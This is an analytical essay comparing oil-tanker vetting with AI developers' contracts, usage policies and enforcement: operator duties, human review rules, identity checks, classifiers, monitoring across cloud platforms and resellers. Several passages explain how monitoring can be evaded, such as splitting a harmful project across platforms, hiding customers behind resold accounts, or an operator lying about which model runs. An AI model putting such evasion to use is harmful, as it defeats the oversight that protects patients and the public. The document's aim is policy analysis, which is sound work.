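The "shadow fleet", which carries oil from countries under sanctions such as Russia and Iran, shows how big a market without vetting can become. Many of its tankers are over 20 years old, according to Fakti.bg's *Tankers in the worlds shadow fleet are a ticking time bomb*. The ships tend to have obscure owners and typically lack cover from the International Group, the association of mutual insurers that covers most large ships against claims by third parties. Estimates of the fleet's size vary because there is no official definition. Atlantic Council's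 *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* cites an estimate by the shipbroker BRS of 1,140 tankers in August 2025, more than 18% of the world's tanker fleet. Kyiv Independent's *Sanctioned shadow fleet oil tankers threaten environmental disaster, FT reports* gives the broker Clarksons' figure of about 1,500 in May 2026.

Anil Sharma, who runs a large ship-recycling company, told the Financial Times that at least a third of the shadow fleet should be scrapped, and perhaps more than half. His business would gain from that, but Alexander Saverys, head of the shipping company CMB Tech, shared his worry. Saverys said in the same report that these ships were uninsured and badly maintained, and that he was surprised there had been no big accident.

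In 2023 an explosion tore apart the tanker *Pablo* off Malaysia, and in December 2024 the *Eagle S* struck five undersea cables in the Gulf of Finland. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), summarising an opinion piece, describes the grounding off Oman of the *Caroline Bezengi*, built in 2001 and carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. By this account, the registered owner had already dissolved, no insurer had come forward, and the clean-up would cost $200 million to $500 million. The account needs confirmation, but if it is right, there is no obvious party from whom Oman could recover that money.

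This fleet grew mainly because Western governments imposed a price cap on Russian oil in December 2022, not because of vetting, and owners may put even well-kept tankers into it for the money. Still, the fleet shows that an oil company's refusal does little harm to an owner who has other customers.

The condition for compliance from the AI example, c < p × L, applies here too. Suppose keeping a tanker up to standard costs its owner $1.5 million a year. The tanker earns $12 million a year from oil companies and would earn $8 million from buyers who don't vet. Refusal by the oil companies would cost the owner $4 million a year, so maintaining the ship pays if neglecting it carries more than a 37.5% chance of refusal. If sanctions raise what the other buyers pay to $11 million a year, refusal costs only $1 million, and the owner saves money by neglecting the ship even if inspectors are certain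 to catch it.

Once a ship has left the mainstream trade, returning is difficult. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet* reports the terms for return that INTERTANKO, a tanker owners' association, proposed in December 2026. They include transparent ownership, recognised class and insurance, and a satisfactory record of inspections and vetting. INTERTANKO doesn't think removal from a sanctions list is enough. Strict terms should discourage owners from leaving, but they also give the owner of a ship that has already left less reason to run it well, since good maintenance alone won't get it back in.

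Governments can still act against such ships, and the Atlantic Council reports that several countries inspected and detained more of them in 2026 than in earlier years. Owners have responded by looking for friendlier countries in which to register their ships. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026) reports that 107 tankers moved to Russia's registry after the start of 2025, most of them already under sanctions.

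### Where a customer's refusal has force

Vetting works best when a few large buyers account for most of the demand. If ten companies charter most of the tankers on a route, an operator rejected by several of them could lose much of its business. A refusal by one of a thousand small firms would cost it very little, and few of those firms could afford to employ people who can read an inspection report.

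Sharing inspection reports lets each buyer learn from inspections others arranged, so a ship can lose work with many companies over a fault that one inspector finds. It also spreads inspectors' mistakes, since a favorable report on a substandard ship will mislead everyone who buys the report.

For vetting to work, a refusal also has to cost the shipowner money. Montenegro and Nylund's *Navigating the Human Factor* describes SIRE as "a ticket to trade", which is true only while shipowners earn more from trade that requires SIRE than from trade that doesn't.

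The hospital in the AI example is in a similar position to the oil company. If one hospital refused the software firm's tool, the firm would lose little. A group of large hospital chains that shared inspection reports could threaten most of the firm's revenue, unless it could easily sell the same tool to clinics that never ask for an inspection report.

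## What do AI developers' contracts require of operators and resellers?

An AI developer can write rules for every customer, mainly through its usage policy, whereas an oil company can only refuse a badly run tanker. The policy binds a customer only because the customer has accepted a contract that incorporates it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business and its users may use the models only in compliance with the usage policy. A business accepts these terms by agreeing to them online or simply by starting to use the service.

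Anthropic can also amend the terms on 30 days' notice. A shipowner can't do this to a charterer under BARECON, so a developer can raise its standards mid-contract much more easily.

### Reaching the end user

In the hospital example, the software firm accepts the developer's terms, but the hospital may never see them. A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so if the hospital breaks the usage policy, the developer probably can't sue it for breach of contract.

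Developers address this gap by making the operator responsible for its users. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, a customer "will not permit" its end users to break OpenAI's policies, and is responsible for everything they do through its application. OpenAI (2026) kept the "will not permit" wording in a version approved in April for US government buyers.

Anthropic's March 2024 terms for Google Cloud customers asked less of operators than its current commercial terms do. They required only "reasonable efforts" to make users comply (Anthropic, 2024), so an operator that had made those efforts could argue that it wasn't in breach when a hospital using its product ignored the rules. The current terms omit that phrase. Both versions let Anthropic cut off an operator because of what one of its users does.

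Explicit flow-down clauses, which oblige the customer to impose the same rules on its own customers, are less common in these documents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain one for synthetic voices, under which a customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require its end users to do the same. For most other rules, the operator is responsible for the result and decides what to put in its own customer contracts.

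A software firm would be unwise to leave the developer's clinician-check requirement out of its own contracts with hospitals. If one hospital skips the check and the developer suspends the firm, the firm loses the model for every hospital it serves. Without a matching clause, it may have no claim against the hospital that caused the suspension.

### Anthropic's policy of November 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. That includes people using its apps, businesses building on its models, customers who buy through cloud providers or authorised resellers, and the end users of the resulting products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in an archive of companies' terms. The September 2025 version also covered authorised resellers, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic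 Usage Policy*.

Some prohibitions apply to every user and every purpose, including those on weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure, malware, sexual abuse of children, election disinformation and tracking people without their consent. Human review doesn't make a prohibited use acceptable. For instance, an operator may not use Claude to recommend whom the police should arrest, even if an officer checks each recommendation. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

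The policy also bans reselling Claude, or passing on access to it, through unauthorised means, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. A reseller that sends a thousand customers' requests through a few personal accounts hides who those customers are, so Anthropic can't tell whether a request comes from a clinic or a fraudster. An operator may build Claude into its own product under the commercial terms, but needs Anthropic's express approval to resell the service itself.

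The policy sets conditions on permitted uses in eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation in one of these areas, and have the authority to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it or anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The operator must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but doesn't have to name the model.

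These conditions used to apply more narrowly. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that they covered outputs shown to consumers, not dealings between businesses. They arguably did not cover a tool that ranked job applicants for an employer's own staff. The 2026 version covers anyone who uses the models to make a high-risk recommendation.

Separate rules apply when dangerous physical equipment acts on a model's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Any limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model.

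Suppose a warehouse robot's arm may move no faster than half a metre per second near people. The operator has to set this limit in the arm's own controller, not just tell the model to respect it, so that a wrong command from the model can't override it. An inspector could test this by commanding two metres per second and measuring the arm's speed. There is no comparably simple test of whether a person has reviewed something meaningfully.

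### A clinic's triage product

Suppose a software firm sells clinics a triage product built on Claude. Patients describe their symptoms in a chat window, and the model classifies each case as emergency, same-day or routine. Anthropic lists triage under both medical advice and access to healthcare, so its requirements for high-risk uses apply.

The firm has to hold each result until a qualified person has reviewed it. The product could show a triage nurse the patient's answers next to the category the model assigned, and release the result only when the nurse confirms or changes it. An overnight mode that sent results straight to patients would break the policy, even if a nurse read them the next morning.

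Waiting for a nurse can also be dangerous for a patient with chest pain. The policy exempts fixed rules under which the model exercises no judgment about the individual, so the firm could program the product to display the emergency number as soon as a patient ticks "chest pain".

Another exemption lets an operator grant someone eligibility for a healthcare service without human review if the decision is "wholly favorable" to that person. The exemption doesn't mention triage. The firm might argue that putting a patient at the front of the queue qualifies, but triage also decides who waits longer, so having the nurse review every case is safer.

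The firm must tell patients, not just the clinic, that they are dealing with AI, either at the start of the chat or in the product's interface. Any advice patients receive must also come with a clear statement that AI helped produce it. If children can use the product, the firm must follow additional guidelines. Anthropic's commercial terms also require the firm to warn users to check factual statements and to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how it uses the model.

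The policy doesn't specify whether the firm or the clinic should provide the nurse, because both count as "users". The firm can build the review screen, but the clinic employs the nurse and decides how much time to allow. If 120 patients use the product each day and a careful review takes two minutes, the reviews require four hours of a nurse's time a day. If the clinic allows one hour, the nurse has thirty seconds per patient. The policy sets no minimum review time, and Anthropic would see the same traffic either way.

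A careful firm would therefore require this staffing in its contract with the clinic. It could also record how long each review takes and how often the nurse changes the category the model assigned. If a nurse has approved 5,000 results without changing one, the firm should check whether the nurse is reading them.

### How OpenAI moved from applications to intermediaries

The firm would need the nurse if it built the product on an OpenAI model instead. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. They also prohibit tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. But OpenAI defines the review in less detail than Anthropic does, and its policies contain no general duty to tell patients that AI helped make a decision about them.

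OpenAI's service terms complicate the firm's position, because they state that the services are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". This is probably a disclaimer and not a ban, because the terms also make customers responsible for obeying the law when they use the services in healthcare. Still, a cautious firm would ask OpenAI in writing whether it allows its services to be used for triage.

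OpenAI used to review applications before they launched. Its policy's changelog shows detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021, and by that November the guidelines listed uses that OpenAI would almost always approve. In March 2022 the company reorganised the guidelines around "App Review". That October it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval after submitting their applications. On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register applications at all, and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods.

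A reviewer who saw the triage product before launch might have noticed that it had no screen for the nurse and rejected it. Even if it had included one, the reviewer couldn't have known whether clinics would staff the screen or the firm would remove it in a later update. Reviewing every application is also slow. At three hours each, 100,000 applications would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for about 167 people.

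Monitoring is easier to apply to every customer than advance review, and it shows what people do with a model rather than what they promised to do. It can catch a request for malware, but it is much worse at detecting that no nurse is reviewing a model's answers to patients, because the symptoms and the answers look the same either way. When OpenAI stopped reviewing applications in advance, it gave up its best opportunity to notice that kind of omission.

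In October 2026 OpenAI brought back prior approval, but only for companies whose platforms let third parties use its models directly. Without this step, OpenAI might see a single account and not know that thousands of businesses were using it. OpenAI can use the review to ask how a platform identifies its customers and what it does about abuse, although the policy doesn't list the criteria for approval. An unapproved platform could still try to pass for an ordinary application.

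The triage firm doesn't need this approval, because OpenAI exempts applications that merely use its models to power their features. It could be hard to tell whether the exemption covers an application that is little more than a chat box sending almost any request to the model unchanged.

OpenAI still does some checking of individual applications in ChatGPT, its chatbot, where other companies can offer apps. Under its terms for the companies that build these apps, OpenAI may review or test an app at any time but has no obligation to monitor it.

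### When a partner supplies the model

A developer that has no contract with an intermediary's customers can make one with them directly. The French developer Mistral AI does this through its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which apply to customers who get its models through a cloud provider or a reseller. Customers accept the terms by using the models, so Mistral can hold them to its rules even though they buy from another company.

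But Mistral may not find out that a customer has broken them. Its terms state that it has no access to the infrastructure or the customer's data, except data in support requests that the partner passes on. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google Cloud customers gave it slightly more information. It couldn't see prompts or answers, but it received figures on how much each customer used the models. It could also require Google to suspend a customer. Anthropic might notice a sudden surge from a stolen account, but it couldn't tell from usage figures that a clinic had stopped reviewing its triage results.

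Some of Mistral's customers receive model weights, which they must keep confidential. They must report any leak immediately, including what happened and what they are doing about it. Mistral marks each customer's copy so that it can trace a leaked model to its source, but the mark doesn't show how the customer uses the model. Mistral also supplies output filters for some products, and a customer that turns them off becomes solely responsible for what the model produces.

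When the contract ends, the customer has seven days to destroy every copy on its own machines, including customised versions, and to certify that it has done so, though it could still keep a copy on a spare disk.

Mistral AI has the right to audit a customer only if the customer bought through a reseller and runs the models on its own machines. Mistral can send an independent auditor once a year, with 30 business days' notice (about six weeks). The audit covers the customer's compliance with its licence and with its duties at the end of the contract. Because the licence allows use only in line with Mistral's policies, the auditor could arguably examine safety too. But the specific remedies are extra fees and the destruction of unauthorised copies, which suggests that Mistral was mainly concerned with unpaid use.

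### What the contracts leave out

The table below compares the three developers' business terms. The OpenAI column describes the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* records a later version, dated 1 January 2026, which may differ in places.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral AI, through partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer audit the operator? | No, but the operator must answer reasonable requests for information | The customer's obligations include no audit | Yes, for resold models on the customer's own machines |
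| What must the operator report? | A compromised or attacked account | Unauthorised access | Leaks of weights or other confidential information |
| Which outside claims must the operator cover? | Those over its inputs, or over use that breaks the policy | Those over its application or content, or over use that breaks the agreement | Those over its products or data, or over use that breaks the terms |
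| When can the developer end the contract? | On 30 days' notice for any reason, or if the operator doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days | If the operator doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days | If the operator doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days |

None of these developers reserves a general right in its terms, like a shipowner's right of inspection, to examine how an operator uses its model. The clearest audit right in OpenAI's documents is in its *Data processing addendum*, which lets customers check once a year how OpenAI handles their data, if data protection law requires such a check.

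The reporting duties protect accounts and trade secrets but don't protect patients. Anthropic invites users to report harmful outputs but doesn't require them to. If the triage product told a patient having a heart attack to book a routine appointment, the software firm could fix the product's instructions without telling the developer. If the fault lay in the model, other firms' triage products might keep making the same mistake.

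A developer could require operators to report serious injuries within, say, 72 hours. Operators would worry that a report might lead to suspension or help a patient sue them. The developer would probably have to promise not to punish an operator merely for reporting, or it would receive very few reports.

The claims in the table matter if an injured patient sues the developer, because an indemnity requires the operator to pay for the developer's defence and any damages. The OpenAI and Mistral indemnities cover claims related to the operator's product whether or not the operator followed the rules. The Anthropic indemnity depends more on a breach of the policy, but it also covers claims related to inputs, which could include the symptoms a patient typed. An operator that would have to pay even if it followed the rules has a good reason to avoid injuring patients, but less reason to follow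 a rule it considers useless.

An indemnity is also worth no more than the operator can pay. BARECON requires insurance, but neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor Mistral's partner terms do.

In return, the developers protect their customers mainly against claims that a model infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Under OpenAI's service terms, its extra cover for a model's outputs doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. This gives operators some reason to leave those features on, but the cover doesn't protect an operator against a claim from an injured patient.

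The developer's own claim for breach of contract may be small. Anthropic caps each side's liability, apart from indemnities, at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that paid $80,000 could owe Anthropic at most $80,000 for breaking the usage policy. In the hospital example, losing the model would cost the software firm $2 million, so suspension is a far bigger threat than a lawsuit by the developer.

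Suspension is also faster than termination. Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the policy, and it owes nothing for the customer's losses. OpenAI and Mistral can also suspend customers for breaches without first giving them 30 days to fix the problem.

### Who should write the rules?

Klyman compared the usage policies of 30 developers in 2024 and found that they varied widely. Explicit bans on disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only eight policies mentioned medical advice and seven mentioned weapons. Anthropic's policy had 69 categories of prohibited use, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. These counts exaggerate some differences, because Klyman counted a category only when the wording closely matched. A short policy that banned all illegal activity could forbid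 much of what a long one listed.

Klyman also couldn't tell how far developers' contracts with their partners changed the rules. Terms like Mistral's now set out what a partner's customer has to accept, but not what the developer and the partner agreed between themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both attached detailed conditions to high-stakes uses and now explicitly ban weapons development, but two policies are too few to infer how the other 28 have changed.

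The policies differ on politics. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ban on campaigning and lobbying to uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target particular voters. OpenAI's 2026 policy still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Whether a candidate may use AI to draft an honest leaflet therefore depends partly on which company supplies the model.

This variation supports the objection that private firms are setting public rules. As Klyman points out, developers alone decide which uses are acceptable. Anthropic's requirement for a reviewer affects how clinics treat patients, but no legislature voted for it. Patients and voters also had no formal say in that requirement or in OpenAI's latest policy, which OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026 and put into force 30 days later.

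Defenders of these rules can reply that suppliers have always attached conditions to what they sell, and that an operator who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. The rules also don't replace the law. Anthropic tells users to follow local law where it conflicts with the high-risk requirements or adds to them. If no law yet requires a nurse to check the triage results, dropping the developer's rule might mean nobody checks them.

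This reply works well in the nurse's case, because the rule mainly burdens firms and clinics that chose the product and protects patients who had no part in choosing it. The reply is weaker for lawful political activity, especially if only a few developers make good enough models and they all impose similar bans. Public rules can have the same problem. Klyman reports that Chinese government guidance issued in 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including "subverting state power".

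## How does a developer enforce its terms while it hosts the model?

A developer that hosts its own model can enforce its usage policy by checking customers before opening their accounts, training the model to put the developer's rules first, filtering requests as they arrive, and reviewing usage later.

Suppose the software firm in the hospital example builds its discharge-letter tool on Claude. Before the firm releases an update, one of its engineers asks Claude to search the tool's code for security flaws. Anthropic permits customers to test systems they own, but the engineer's request looks a lot like the first step of an attack.

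### Opening an account

In some cases, such as before it grants certain capabilities, Anthropic first verifies the identity of the person opening the account. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check typically takes less than five minutes. The person shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when, for example, it reviews an appeal.

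The identity check ties an account to a real person, which should make it harder for someone Anthropic has banned to come back. It doesn't show what the firm will build, and it doesn't cover the hospital's staff, who never open an account with Anthropic. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that identity checks suit companies that rent out computers for training models, because those customers are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs. Customers who only use a model send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

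Anthropic also refuses customers in some countries, but companies there had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. Anthropic said that governments can compel such companies to share data or work with intelligence agencies. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the rule also covers companies that get Claude through a cloud provider, and that it could cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

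The threshold is open to interpretation. Suppose a company in an unsupported region owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm. Both are majority stakes, but the first company's indirect share of the software firm is only 36%. Anthropic would refuse the firm if it considered each stake separately and accept it if it multiplied them. A shareholder with 49% may also control a firm in practice.

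Anthropic's filters may block requests from an engineer who wants to find security flaws. Customers who do cybersecurity or life-science work can apply to have some of these safeguards adjusted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, offers three levels of access, up from one. Anthropic asks applicants to identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work, and attest to the security controls that their chosen level requires. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but only for "Defense" access. An attestation is easier to obtain than an inspection, but it offers less protection if the applicant is lying.

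### Which instructions win

Once the account is open, the firm writes standing instructions for the model. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both documents rank the developer's rules above the operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions above the end user's. (The Model Spec uses "developer" to mean the operator.) Both companies train their models to follow this ranking.

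The firm may limit Claude to writing discharge letters. If a nurse then asks for help planning a holiday, Claude should decline, because the firm's instruction outranks the request. The firm may also give the tool its own name, since Anthropic doesn't require operators to reveal which model they use. But it may not tell Claude to convince patients that they are talking to a human. Anthropic's rule against this outranks the firm's instructions, so Claude should tell a patient who sincerely asks that it is an AI.

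This training affects people whom the contract doesn't bind. The hospital never accepted Anthropic's terms, but its staff use a model that Anthropic has trained to follow them. The training also works without anyone at Anthropic watching the conversation. Its main weakness is that the model has only the text it is given. If the firm's instructions state that a doctor checks every letter, Claude can't find out whether one does. Training also makes the model more likely to follow the terms but doesn't guarantee that it will, which is one reason developers add filters outside the model.

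### Filtering requests as they arrive

Many of these filters are classifiers, programs that score a request or an answer for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides blocked activities into two categories. Some, such as writing ransomware, are almost always malicious, and customers can't get the block on them lifted through the ordinary application. Others are risky but have legitimate uses, and the verification programme is for these.

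Anthropic's policy acknowledges that a block doesn't by itself mean the customer broke a rule. Some hypothetical arithmetic shows why. Suppose one request in 10,000 breaks the rules, and a classifier stops 95% of those but also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, 100 break the rules and the classifier stops 95 of them. It also blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. The chance that a blocked request really broke the rules is therefore

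95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

A developer that terminated customers after a single block would mostly terminate innocent ones.

The developer also has to decide whether to tell customers when it rejects or downgrades their requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic would start informing users when it did so over national security concerns. A notice gives a malicious user some information about where the limits are. But a silent downgrade can be dangerous for an honest operator, whose engineers might take a weak answer as a sign that their code has no flaws and release the update.

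Ansari rated how well output filters would work against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of four roles (developer, operator, end user and modifier) and three levels of ability. Ansari rated the filters adequate against two kinds, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five, and rated none of the paper's twenty mechanisms adequate against an operator with a state's resources. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements, though a second rater checked the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

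### Reviewing usage later

A developer can learn much more about an account from a month of alerts than from a single one. With the same classifier, an innocent firm that sends 1,000 requests a month would trigger about one alert. An account that hides 200 prohibited requests among its 1,000 would trigger about 190. Alert counts are less useful for judging a firm whose normal work resembles misuse. A company that tests software for security flaws may set off the classifier constantly, so a reviewer has to look at what it is doing.

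Later review can also catch misuse that looks harmless one request at a time. A request to summarise one person's recent posts is ordinary, but an account that repeats it every morning for three months may be tracking that person without consent, which Anthropic bans.

Developers also learn of problems from users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports and Anthropic's own detection as the two pillars of enforcement for the services it covers. User reporting works better for people who use Claude directly than for the hospital's patients. Since the firm doesn't have to name the model its tool uses, a patient who receives a dangerous letter may not know that Anthropic is involved.

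If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow its requests, or limit, suspend or terminate its access. The milder steps are useful when a customer has many innocent users. If one hospital employee misuses the letter tool, Anthropic could warn the firm and require it to block the employee, instead of cutting off every hospital that uses the tool.

Slowing an account also limits the damage while someone investigates:

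requests sent before the developer acts = requests allowed per hour × hours until it acts.

A developer can limit an account's request rate as soon as it suspects abuse. Cutting the rate from 1,000 requests an hour to 50 would reduce the most an abusive account could send in a day from 24,000 to 1,200. The limit would inconvenience an honest operator, but the operator's product would keep working for some users.

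### What 11.4 million bans can't show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans. Earlier editions of the page give 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 1.45 million for the second (Anthropic, January 2026).

The nearly eightfold rise in six months could mean more abuse, better detection, stricter rules or more customers. It could also mean that each abuser is opening more accounts, since every fake account can add to the total. Anthropic doesn't break the figure down by reason or type of customer. It may include underage users, people in unsupported countries and companies that broke the usage policy, so the number of operators among the 11.4 million is unknown.

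The total number of bans also can't show what share of the accounts that broke the rules Anthropic missed. If every ban was correct, the total would be the same whether Anthropic caught 95% of 12 million such accounts or 10% of 114 million.

About 11% of appeals succeeded, which gives a little evidence of how often accounts are banned by mistake. If 11% of all bans were wrong, that would be about 1.2 million accounts, but the true share should be lower because people who know they have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal. But some people with a good case won't bother to appeal when they can find another chatbot.

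Detection may vary widely with the kind of violation. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports. Software had matched material to a known image in 12,614 of them. Only 193 were in a category that covers grooming, trafficking and similar offences, where there may be no known image to match. Such offences may be rarer on Claude, or Anthropic may find them harder to recognise.

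A developer could estimate how many violations it misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged accounts. Most of those accounts would belong to innocent customers, who might object. Alternatively, its staff could open test accounts, break the rules in agreed ways, and count how many of these violations the system catches. This would not invade customers' privacy, but it would test only for the kinds of violation the staff thought of.

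### Who monitors on the cloud platforms?

A developer can review usage itself only if it receives the traffic. Otherwise, it has to rely on somebody else to review it. Whether the developer receives the traffic depends on where the customer buys access, even for the same model.

| Where the customer gets Claude | Who monitors its use | What reaches Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Prompts and answers, within its privacy terms |
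| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No prompts or answers |
| Google Cloud | Google | Usage figures, under Anthropic's 2024 terms |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Content that its safety systems flag |

Ansari examined the companies' documentation as it stood in May 2026. On Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, abuse monitoring had a standard 90-day tier and a 60-day tier for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Customers could also record their requests to models from developers other than Google, along with the answers, in a database they owned. Anthropic wouldn't receive these records unless the customer chose to share them.

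Ansari left out OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure platform, reasoning that the service is essentially OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls added. That may be fair for a survey of technical features, but it leaves open which company's staff would read a suspicious prompt, which an operator that handles medical records would want to know.

Splitting the monitoring between companies makes it harder to detect misuse by a customer who uses several platforms. If someone splits a harmful project equally among Bedrock, Google and Anthropic, each company may see too little to act on. The companies could warn each other about banned customers without sharing what those customers wrote. They would also need a way for a wrongly banned customer to get its access restored by all three.

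Anthropic's programme for cyber customers shows that a developer can still set conditions on access when its model runs on someone else's platform. A Bedrock customer can get the relaxed safeguards only if it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which it keeps the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic doesn't see the traffic, but it requires that someone monitor the traffic if the customer is to use the more dangerous capabilities.

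### Privacy against monitoring

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari. If OpenAI approves, a customer can have its content excluded from those logs or choose zero data retention.

The hospital has good reasons to want nothing stored. Discharge letters contain diagnoses, and the patients never agreed to let a reviewer at an AI company read them. Stored records can leak, and governments can ask for them. Anthropic notes that the legal requests it handles may cover the content of conversations. As Ansari argues, monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a model's training.

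But the privacy setting also affects people outside the contract. The victim of a cyberattack had no say in whether the attacker's AI provider kept logs. The hospital itself might benefit from monitoring if a thief stole its login and used its account for fraud.

It seems reasonable to monitor customers more closely the more harm they could do. Anthropic partly does this for cyber work. Its *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for relaxed safeguards, said that organisations with zero data retention weren't currently eligible and should contact their sales representative. Under a rule like that, the hospital could draft its letters in private, but the engineer looking for help with finding security flaws would have to let someone keep a record.

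The hospital and the engineer may be using the same model, and harmful requests can come through the hospital's account as easily as through the engineer's. When the developer stores no records, it relies almost entirely on its real-time filters to stop these requests. Better filters therefore let a developer safely offer more privacy.

### Unauthorised resellers

Unauthorised resale hides the real customers from the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic described commercial proxy services that used networks of fraudulent accounts to sell access to Claude. A Russian-language report, *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude*, notes that Anthropic's November policy also added a ban on using stolen or fictitious payment details to obtain paid features.

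Reselling interferes with later review as well as with identity checks. If hundreds of people share an account, one person's pattern of misuse may go unnoticed among everyone else's requests. When the developer bans the account, the harmless customers lose access along with the abuser, and all of them can look for another reseller.

Buyers also take a risk, because an unauthorised reseller can read whatever passes through its service and may supply a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Ansari notes that a dishonest operator could lie about which model is running. Special hardware can produce a cryptographic proof of which model gave an answer, but Ansari found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service. A clinic that bought its triage model through an unauthorised reseller might test one model thoroughly and then unknowingly use another with its patients.

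### OpenAI and Cursor

A customer that was acceptable when it signed up may later get a new owner. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it planned to stop supplying Cursor.

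OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It claimed that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. Cursor's custom contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so OpenAI would have lost that right if it had waited for a breach.

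OpenAI proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. It would not supply any future models, including Astra, in the meantime. An operator in Cursor's position could therefore fall behind competitors well before it lost access.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX under which the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and offer the newer GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and that OpenAI improved its own safeguards.

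OpenAI may have used the threat of withdrawal to get better terms. But it also sells Codex, a competing programming tool, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument". Clubic repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI reversed its decision because it wanted more revenue before going public. The best evidence of how much safety mattered would be the new protections, which the companies haven't published.

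The threat was also weaker than it looked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor users' traffic. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor and SpaceX had launched their own model, Grok 4.5, in July. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that this wouldn't have worked for autocomplete, background agents and several other features. Cursor's L in the compliance condition was therefore small for a company of its size.

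The software firm in the hospital example has far more to lose because its whole product runs on one model. Under Anthropic's standard terms, it would get 30 days' notice. If it needed 120 days to rebuild the tool on another model and retest the letters, hospitals would be without the tool for 90 days. Even with Cursor's 76 days, they would be without it for 44.

European law may not help the firm much. According to The Next Web, EU rules have let cloud customers leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days since September 2025. The rules don't protect a customer whose provider ends the service, and nobody has ruled on whether they cover access to an AI model. The firm could negotiate a longer notice period, as Cursor apparently did, or keep a second model tested and ready. A second model would protect the hospitals from a sudden cutoff, but the firm would also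 have less reason to fear being cut off for breaking the developer's rules.

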